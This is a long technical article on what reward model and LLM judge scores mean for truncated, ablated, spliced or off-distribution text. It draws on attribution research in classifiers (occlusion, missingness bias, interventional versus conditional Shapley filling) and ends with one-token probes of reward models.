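# Reward Model and Judge Scores on Ablated, Fragmentary and Off-Distribution Text

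## How evaluators are trained and what altered text asks of them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to track how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts. An LLM judge, a newer kind of grader, is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions to grade or compare responses. Both are evaluators, meaning models that grade text, as are the learned metrics that researchers use for translation and summarization.

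Developers build most evaluators to grade complete responses, but researchers also give them other inputs, such as the first half of an answer, an answer with a sentence missing, a single word, or a solution placed under the wrong question. To find out which sentence earned a high score, researchers can delete sentences one at a time and see how the score changes, a method borrowed from work on classifiers. To steer a language model while it is still writing, they need a score before the response is finished. The evaluator returns a score in every case, but what that score means depends a good deal on how the evaluator acquired its scoring scale.

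### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training data for a reward model are comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person reads two responses and marks the better one; $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. To turn such verdicts into scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any real number, and then divides top and bottom by the strength of the chosen response. What remains is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, of a difference:

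$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training looks for weights that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing, on average over all the pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

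If the two responses get equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, its predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A lead of one point multiplies the predicted odds of winning by $e$, about 2.7.

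The network that computes $r_\theta$ is normally a language model with a small addition. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an early example at OpenAI to grade summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a linear layer with one output. The language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal vector, the hidden state, at each one. The standard implementation, which Lambert gives in code, applies the linear layer only to the hidden state at the last real token, usually a marker that closes the response.

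The architecture doesn't require this choice, since the linear layer can produce a score from the hidden state at any token. Because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, a score read mid-sentence is the same one the model would return if the text stopped there without a closing marker. But Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the standard training recipe applies the loss only to the final token and discards the outputs at all earlier ones. Stiennon and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that their reward model gives rewards for entire summaries and none at intermediate steps.

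### Why a score of zero has no meaning of its own

Suppose one reward model scores two responses to the same prompt 5 and 3, and a second scores them −95 and −97. Both predict that the first response wins 88% of the time, so they incur the same loss, and no number of further comparisons between responses to that prompt could show that one model is right and the other wrong.

The general statement allows a different shift for every prompt. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

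$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

because $f(x)$ appears twice and cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such an $f(x)$, and state as a lemma that equivalent reward functions produce the same preference probabilities. A second lemma explains why developers can live with the ambiguity. In RLHF the ideal trained model takes the original model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant that sets how far training may move the model, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies every response to the prompt by the same factor, and the rescaling removes it. The job that reward models exist to do never needs a zero.

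Researchers set the zero point of reward scores by convention, and their conventions differ. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged 0. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adds a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the average reward toward 0. To split a response's score into one increment per token, Nikulkov assumes that an empty response scores 0 so that the increments add up. A reader therefore can't tell from a score of −0.4 whether half a sentence is bad, at least without another response to the same prompt for comparison.

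Score differences between prompts are less reliable than differences within one prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 1, the gap of 3 includes $f(x)$ for the first prompt minus $f(x)$ for the second, and the loss determines neither value. In practice these shifts probably vary less than the algebra allows, because the same weights score every prompt and the shifts can't all be set independently. Developers can also collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, an option that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explores. Enough of these comparisons would link the prompts and leave only one undetermined constant for the whole scale. The usual datasets, however, contain only pairs that share a prompt.

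### LLM judges and process reward models

An LLM judge needs no special training and has no linear layer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice as combining the material under evaluation with a context, typically a prompt template, and letting an LLM generate the verdict. The verdict may be a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a selection from several options. Some pipelines average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the LLM assigns to each, to get a finer number. Because the instructions can describe the ends of the scale in words, a judge's 7 out of 10 can be interpreted on its own, unlike a reward model's 7. That meaning depends on the instructions, though, and Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes in the prompt can change the result. Under the prompt for MT-Bench, an influential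 test of chatbots, the judge should consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and disregard length. The prompt has no rule for an answer that stops halfway, so a judge could reasonably mark the answer down as incomplete or grade only the part that is there.

A process reward model scores a solution after each step, so its training includes unfinished solutions. An outcome reward model instead gives feedback on the complete response (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the process reward model predicts, after the last token of each step in a mathematical solution, whether that step is correct. Each score is a probability, so it lies on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 with no arbitrary constant added. To compare whole solutions, *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the step probabilities, so three steps at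 0.9 each give 0.73. Because every factor is at most 1, cutting steps from the end of a solution can only raise the product or leave it unchanged, and a truncated solution can outscore the full one simply because it has fewer steps.

### Kinds of altered text

An example prompt is "Pens cost 3 dollars each. I buy 4 and pay with a 20-dollar bill. How much change do I get?" A short response to it is "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars."

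| Kind of text | Definition | The example, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The beginning of a response, cut off at some point | "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." |
| Ablated text | A response from which someone has deleted or blanked out a part | "The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars." Or: "Four pens cost ____ dollars. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars." |
| Spliced text | Pieces joined together that did not belong together | The full response, placed under the question "How many legs do three spiders have?" |
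| Off-distribution text | Text unlike the inputs on which the evaluator was trained | "dollars 8 the is pens change four 12 cost" |

The two ablated versions differ in their baseline, which is what replaces the removed part. One has nothing there and the other has a visible blank. An evaluator may well score the two strings differently, even though a reader loses the same information in both if the blanked and deleted spans match. The spliced example adds a complication for Bradley-Terry models because it changes the prompt. The shift $f(x)$ may change with the prompt, so subtracting the new score from the old one no longer cancels the arbitrary part.

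Off-distribution, the last row of the table, describes how a text compares with a particular evaluator's training data, whereas prefix, ablated and spliced describe what someone did to the text. The two often don't coincide. Deleting the first sentence of the pen example leaves an ordinary, complete answer like those in any preference dataset. A prefix that ends after a finished step is routine input for a process reward model but unusual input for a model trained only on finished responses. Even a model described that way may have seen truncated text in training. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small reward model on 8,000 preference pairs and truncated each combined prompt and response to 512 tokens, so any that ran longer would have been cut off in training but kept a label that a reader had presumably given to the whole text.

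### Four questions a score might answer

Scoring an altered response to learn about the original, or about the evaluator, is a counterfactual query. Readers could interpret the score as an answer to at least four different questions, and much of the trouble with such scores comes from asking one question and reporting the answer to another.

The output question is what the evaluator returns on that exact string. Running the evaluator answers it completely, however strange the text is. The answer is worth knowing if, for instance, a system in use will receive such strings.

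The completion question is what score the text would get, on average, once somebody finished it. For a prefix $y_{1:k}$, the first $k$ tokens of a response, the quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,Y) \mid x,\, y_{1:k}\,\big]$$

where $Y$ is a full response that begins with the prefix. The average runs over possible continuations, so it depends on who writes them, as Nikulkov points out. Imagine that the pen solution starts with a slip: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 13 dollars." A careful writer catches the error and goes on to the right answer, a careless one hands back 7 dollars, and the same prefix has a high expected score with the first writer and a low one with the second. Whether the step is correct is a separate matter (it is wrong in both cases). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) draws the line by name: process reward models judge the current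 step, and value models estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from there. The literature doesn't keep to this usage. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that some authors define process reward models as estimators of eventual success, so the label on a model doesn't settle which of the two its scores are for.

The contribution question is how much the removed part added to the original score. It concerns the original response, and the altered text is only an instrument for measuring it. The simplest measurement is the leave-one-out effect, the full score minus the score with one part removed:

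$$r(x,y) - r(x,\,y \text{ without the part})$$

Subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels the arbitrary constant. The difference still depends on the choice of baseline, so deleting a sentence and blanking it can give different estimates of its effect. Shapley values, a more elaborate alternative, average a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

The quality question is how good a person would find the altered text as it stands. The reward model learned from human verdicts on finished responses, and few such verdicts exist for altered ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, observe that people find unfinished texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. The task is hard partly because the instruction is ambiguous, since a person grading half an answer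 has to decide whether to grade it as a complete answer or as the start of one.

These distinctions make little difference when a response is finished and unaltered. There is nothing left to write, so the expected score after completion is the score itself. Nothing has been removed, so there is no contribution to work out. The score may still differ from what people think of the response, but that is the ordinary error developers already try to measure. This is probably why it feels natural to keep treating the score as a measure of quality after the text has been altered.

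In the pen example, any competent writer would very likely continue "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars" to the correct answer, but the customer who asked about change would find that sentence alone a poor reply. A reward model trained only on finished responses might score it high or low, and nothing in its training would make the score match either judgment. The ablated version, "The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars," may please the customer as much as the original did. If the evaluator also scores the two equally, the deleted first sentence has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though whoever solved the problem needed that multiplication to get the 12. If the score drops, the difference in scores alone can't show whether the cause was the missing calculation or the odd way the text now begins.

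## Deleting words and image regions from classifiers

Researchers deleted parts of the inputs to classifiers years before they tried this on reward models. A classifier reads a sentence or an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative". By deleting parts, researchers hoped to obtain attributions, numbers that show how much each word or image region contributed to the output. Deletion is easier to study in classifiers than in reward models because probabilities have a fixed scale and test data come with correct labels, so an experimenter can see when a prediction on a damaged input is wrong. Many of these predictions were wrong, and researchers still disagree about how to fix these errors.

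### Occlusion and its baseline

Occlusion, the simplest method, measures the leave-one-out effect, with a probability in place of a reward. For a sentence $x$, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of the word $x_i$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

$y$ is the label that the classifier chose for the complete sentence, $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave that label, and $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without its $i$th word. Testing every word in a sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ extra runs of the classifier. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each word's internal vector changes.

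The term $x_{-i}$ does not specify the baseline, meaning what takes the place of the deleted input. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is not clever" a 5% chance of being positive. Deleting "not" leaves "The plot is clever", which might get 95%. Replacing "not" with a blank marker might give 60%, and replacing it with "hardly" might give 6%. The importance of "not" to the negative verdict is then 0.90, 0.55 or 0.01, and each is correct for its baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should be instead.

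The problem is more obvious with images, because a deleted pixel leaves a gap that has to be filled. Experimenters have used black, the average color, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. These fillings were meant to carry no information, but they may still affect a network's output, depending on what it learned in training. Most networks were not trained on photographs with black squares in them.

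### Confident predictions from scraps

If occlusion finds the important words, deleting the unimportant ones should leave a short text that still makes sense. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the importances for as long as the prediction stays the same. They search over several removal orders to look for the shortest result.

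Feng and colleagues tried three tasks. In SQuAD, a network finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They deleted words only from the question or the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one network correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained of the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

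People could not do this. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers either the full or the reduced version of 200 correctly classified examples per task.

| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

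The small drop for "neither" may only mean that people choose that label when they have little information. When workers compared the reduced inputs with inputs of the same length made by deleting words at random, they preferred each about half the time.

The network's 91% confidence is unjustified, even though the intact paragraph narrows the possible answers and a network that must always pick one may guess well. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, because nothing in it pushed the networks to lower their confidence on fragments. In a second example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named practice sites for two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it the question has no definite answer, yet the network's confidence hardly changed. Occlusion would have rated "Broncos" unimportant, which would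 have been accurate for this network.

The ratings are also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed.

Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs while keeping their answers on normal ones. Accuracy changed by no more than a percentage point. The average length of reduced inputs rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words for SQuAD questions, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 for SNLI sentences, so the networks still needed very little text to repeat their original answers.

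Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same behavior in image networks using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% remained. Networks trained on whole photographs classified these masked images as accurately as the originals. Their average confidence rose slightly, by 0.012 to 0.035 depending on the architecture, although people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels.

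Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% remnants, and these classified the remnants of test images with little loss of accuracy. They therefore argue that the dots carry real statistical patterns of the dataset, which a network can pick up without learning what a ship or a frog looks like, and that the original networks were not just behaving oddly on odd inputs.

Two things weaken the conclusion somewhat. First, one network classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks reached only 25.8% to 29.2%, even when they had the same architecture and differed only in their training run. Guessing would give 10%. Second, the original network selected which pixels to keep in support of its own prediction, so the positions of those pixels could reveal that prediction to a new network. Still, an evaluator that gives a mutilated input a high score may have been relying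 all along on patterns that people don't notice, so the score isn't necessarily an artifact of the mutilation.

### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examined how removing parts of an image can itself distort a classifier's predictions. The researchers blacked out square patches in photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used image network. When half of each photograph was black, the predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was classifying the pattern of black squares, which looks a bit like a crossword.

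Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. It appeared even when they removed the least relevant patches first, so most of it can't be due to lost information. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

For comparison, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, each tagged with its position. An experimenter can drop a patch from the set without replacing it. When patches were dropped this way, the transformer mostly kept its predictions, and where it changed them, the new label was usually related to the old one. This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, but a further experiment helps separate their effects. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much steadier,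 while the transformer behaved much as before, which suggests that unfamiliar black squares had caused most of ResNet-50's earlier instability.

The bias also affects attributions. LIME, a popular attribution method, removes random sets of image regions, records the predictions, and fits a linear model whose coefficients rank the regions. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colors and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colors. The ResNet-50 rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were dropped instead of filled with a color.

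A standard check on an attribution is to remove its top-ranked regions and see how soon the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues applied this check to each network's own LIME ranking, to rankings from a retrained copy and from the other architecture, and to a random ranking. The transformer's own ranking changed its prediction fastest, as it should. On ResNet-50, all four rankings did about equally well, because the bias from removing regions hid any difference between a real attribution and a random one.

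### Learned evidence and accidents of training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if replacing words in the input changes a particular trained model's output, there is no ambiguity about the cause: the replacement changed it. They disagree with the usual complaint about such experiments, that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar, they say, means asking about a different model with different training.

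Hase and colleagues' own argument is about what people take an attribution to mean. A reader who hears that a word was important will assume that the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. But the output also depends on what they call the model prior, meaning the designer's choices before training, such as the training settings, and on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The prior and the seed have more influence on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data do not constrain the output as they do on familiar ones. Hase and colleagues call the resulting attributions "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because readers receive a different kind of information from the kind they expect.

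They illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A word's importance is how much BERT's positive rating drops when the word is replaced with the mask token, a marker for a hidden word. Because each input has only one word, every measurement subtracts the same number, the rating for a lone mask token. That token never occurs in the training data. Suppose two training runs both rate "excellent" as 98% positive, but one happens to rate the mask token 50% positive and the other 90%. The importance of "excellent" is then 0.48 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, though both runs learned the same thing about the word.

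The strength of this argument depends on its premise about readers, which Hase and colleagues suggest is true of the typical person. Someone who only wants to know how the model reacts to a mask token has no reason to object to either number.

They also measured how strange different ways of removing tokens are to a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two text datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed tokens with the mask token or blocked attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on other tokens, to the removed ones. Cutting tokens out and closing the gap lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.72 points more. Replacing a token's vector with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more.

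### Retraining on ablated inputs

If ablated inputs cause problems because they are unfamiliar, one obvious remedy is to train the classifier on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). To test an attribution method, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest with an average color in every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply.

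Their control experiment shows how much the retraining matters. ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on such altered images reached 63.53% on them. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, but the original network could not use it. Under this stricter test, several popular attribution methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

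ROAR requires a lot of computation: Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each. It also no longer tests the original network, as they acknowledge. It measures how well a newly trained network can perform without the removed pixels, which depends largely on the data. If two regions carry the same information, removing one doesn't reduce the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on the removed region.

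Song, Cha and Seo later found, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), that the ROAR score can mislead. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network that produced it, yet blurring maps before running the procedure improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be that a blurred map removes solid blobs of pixels, which are harder to infer from neighboring pixels than scattered ones are. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network had 62% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed at scattered random positions, but only 5% when the same share was removed as one random rectangle.

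Hase and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Training, takes less compute because it requires only one training run. For each example in a training batch, it adds a copy that keeps the original label but has 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Over six datasets, accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on ablated inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points. The choice of baseline then made almost no difference.

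This training gives the output for a fragment a definite meaning, since an ideal model would return the probability of the label given the remaining words. Feng and colleagues instead trained their networks toward maximum uncertainty on reduced inputs. The meaning of a fragment's score therefore depends on which method the developer used.

Some results looked worse after Counterfactual Training. When Hase and colleagues searched at random for words whose removal would lower the model's confidence, the drop they could achieve was up to 24 points smaller than in ordinary models. They think the larger drops in ordinary models are partly artificial, since strange inputs more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme. Counterfactual Training helps only developers who are willing to use the retrained model, because the attributions it gives are for that model and not the one already in service.

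### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another approach leaves the model alone and repairs the input. Let $S$ be the set of parts that the experimenter keeps, $x_S$ their values, and $\bar S$ the removed parts. There are two common ways to average over possible contents of the gap:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

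The interventional version, $v_{\text{int}}$, fills the gap with values drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the parts that remain. The conditional version, $v_{\text{cond}}$, uses only values that occur together with the remaining parts. For example, if an experimenter removes the sex from a medical record with the entries "female" and "pregnant", about half of the records filled interventionally describe pregnant men, while conditional filling always restores "female".

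Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional filling. Interventional filling gives the model spliced inputs that it was never trained on, which they describe as garbage in, garbage out. They test this on artificial data where the right answer is known. Each data point had 20 numbers that normally agreed, but in 1% of the points the first five numbers broke the pattern. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, so an attribution should give the first five numbers the most credit. Interventional attributions failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional attributions failed far less often. The interventional calculation went wrong because splicing also broke the agreement between the numbers, which created new outliers.

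The main difficulty with conditional filling is that the conditional distribution is rarely known. Frye and colleagues train additional models to learn it. Estimating it directly from the data can fail badly. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that if a record shares no feature value with any other record, all its features receive equal credit whatever the model does. Research on better estimates continues, for instance in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

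For text, conditional filling means using a language model to generate likely replacement words and averaging the classifier's outputs over them. Hase and colleagues tested this as a baseline, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best baseline. A fluent replacement can lower accuracy by changing the meaning, even though fluent text should be the most familiar input to the classifier. If a language model fills "The plot is ____ clever" with "very", the classifier will correctly classify the sentence as positive, but the experiment will count this as an error because the original label was negative. Accuracy is therefore a doubtful measure of how natural a replacement is.

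Conditional filling also changes what is measured. The result is the output one would expect from knowing only the parts that remain, rather than the model's reaction to a gap. When only the beginning of a response remains, this is the output expected for the completed response.

### The case for unnatural inputs

Janzing and colleagues dispute that strange inputs are a defect. They argue that an attribution should describe the function a model computes, and that a function has a value at every possible input, including those that never occur in the world. A program's inputs cause its output, and an experimenter tests a cause by setting it and leaving everything else unchanged, as interventional filling does. On this view, the link between pregnancy and sex in real patients doesn't matter, because the attribution is meant to explain how the program behaves.

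They support this with a small example. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 0.5. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs. Under conditional filling, learning that either input is 1 reveals that the other is 1 too, so whichever input is learned first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 0.25, so half the credit goes to $x_2$, which the function ignores. Under interventional filling, learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, and $x_1$ gets all the credit.

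The argument applies to SHAP, a widely used software package for attributions. SHAP was meant to compute conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones because these were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues hold that interventional values were the right choice in theory too, and they warned others against "improving" the package by switching to conditional ones.

Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar position from an axiom they call Dummy, which requires that a feature the model doesn't use receive zero credit. Conditional filling violates this axiom in ordinary practice. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The finished model used only three of the measurements, but conditional attributions also gave credit to the other seven. If a law forbade using one of those seven, such an attribution could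 make the model appear to violate the law when it didn't.

Frye and colleagues respond with the reverse case, in which a biased model appears unbiased. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the people, presumably because other entries carry much the same information. Its interventional attribution for sex was zero, but its conditional attributions were similar to the original network's. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same weakness of interventional attribution for models that rely entirely on race. By altering such a model only at inputs that never occur, someone can remove the interventional attribution for race without changing the model's decisions about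 real people.

The disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. The interventional answer for the adjusted census network is literally correct, because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, but it is the wrong answer for anyone who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the application. In their first example, loan applicants want to lower a model's estimate of their risk. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones to average values. The estimated risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, since it includes only features that the model uses. In their second example, from biology, they simulated a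 drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional attributions, which spread credit over the whole group, recovered more of the 40 genes.

This compromise has been influential, but the experiments behind it use linear models. In a linear model, changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect everywhere, including at impossible inputs. Such models can't reproduce what happened with ResNet-50, whose behavior on black squares had little to do with its behavior on photographs. Janzing and colleagues' argument justifies asking how a network responds to an unnatural input, but it doesn't establish that the response reveals how the network handled the natural one.

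By 2026, few expect either side to win outright. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and treat the choice between the two kinds of filling as one that researchers must make and report. The two agree only when the parts of the input are statistically independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

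### Measuring and calibrating the bias in 2026

Recent work tries to separate the effect of removal itself from the effect of the content removed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background. It uncovers both step by step and records the difference between the model's outputs at each step. If the two complete images get nearly the same output, any differences along the way count as "fragility". If their outputs differ, earlier differences in the same direction count as "evidence". Changing only how the images were uncovered raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The size of a response is therefore a poor guide to its meaning, though the paper notes that fragility can have causes other than unnatural inputs.

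Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in tests of attribution methods for large language models. One such test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that assigns high scores keeps more words and looks better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. After this correction, no method performed best in the test of whether the words rated important are sufficient by themselves.

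Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose to leave both the model and the input alone and correct the output. One of their examples is a network that detects brain tumors in scans. It switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumor remains visible. To measure the bias, they record how often the model predicts each label on intact inputs and on randomly ablated ones, and compute the divergence between the two sets of frequencies. Their correction, MCal, takes the vector $z$ of raw scores that the model gives the labels and replaces it with

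$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an ablated input matches the model's own prediction on the intact input as often as possible. For $m$ labels, this requires fitting $m^2 + m$ numbers, a tiny fraction of what retraining involves, and any local optimum is also a global one. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate.

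Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often left less bias than retraining or changes to the architecture, although retraining did better on the brain scans. For the text experiments, they used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Such a simple correction could not work if the bias were deeply entangled with the rest of the computation, so they conclude that the bias is often superficial. MCal needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial LLMs don't provide.

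The correction assumes that removing part of an input should leave the prediction unchanged. This is reasonable for small, irrelevant patches. But if a black patch covers the tumor, "healthy" becomes a sensible reading of what is left, and the training objective still counts it as an error. The bias measure has the same problem, because it treats any overall shift in the labels as distortion. An attribution computed after the correction describes the corrected model, and the correction may have removed some of the effect of real evidence along with the bias.

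A reward model returns one number, so the same formula could only rescale the score and shift it. Suppose a developer removes one sentence at a time from a response and applies one correction to all the shortened versions. If the scale factor is positive, the correction doesn't change the ranking of the versions or of the sentences' leave-one-out effects. If one deletion leaves a smooth text and another leaves a sentence that begins mid-thought, the correction can't remove the first version's advantage.

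## Scoring one-word, empty and nonsense responses

A reward model has too many possible inputs to test them all, but single-token responses are few enough to test completely. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and supplied every token in each model's vocabulary, one at a time, as the whole reply.

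### Every token in the vocabulary

The ten models ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, in January 2025. Each was based on an open language model from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000. Besides English words, both vocabularies include pieces of words, text in other languages and scripts, code snippets, emoji, runs of blank space and control tokens, which mark the structure of a conversation. Sorting a model's scores gives a complete ranking of its vocabulary, so the top token is certain to be the model's highest-scoring one-token reply.

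Two small models from the same developer produced different rankings. The 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest at 4.56, followed by "felicity" at 4.47. The word "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own, scored slightly lower. The model's lowest scores, around −9.6, went to slurs and words for violent crimes. The 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama ranked "freedom" first at 3.36 and "LOVE" fourth at 3.25. Most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43.

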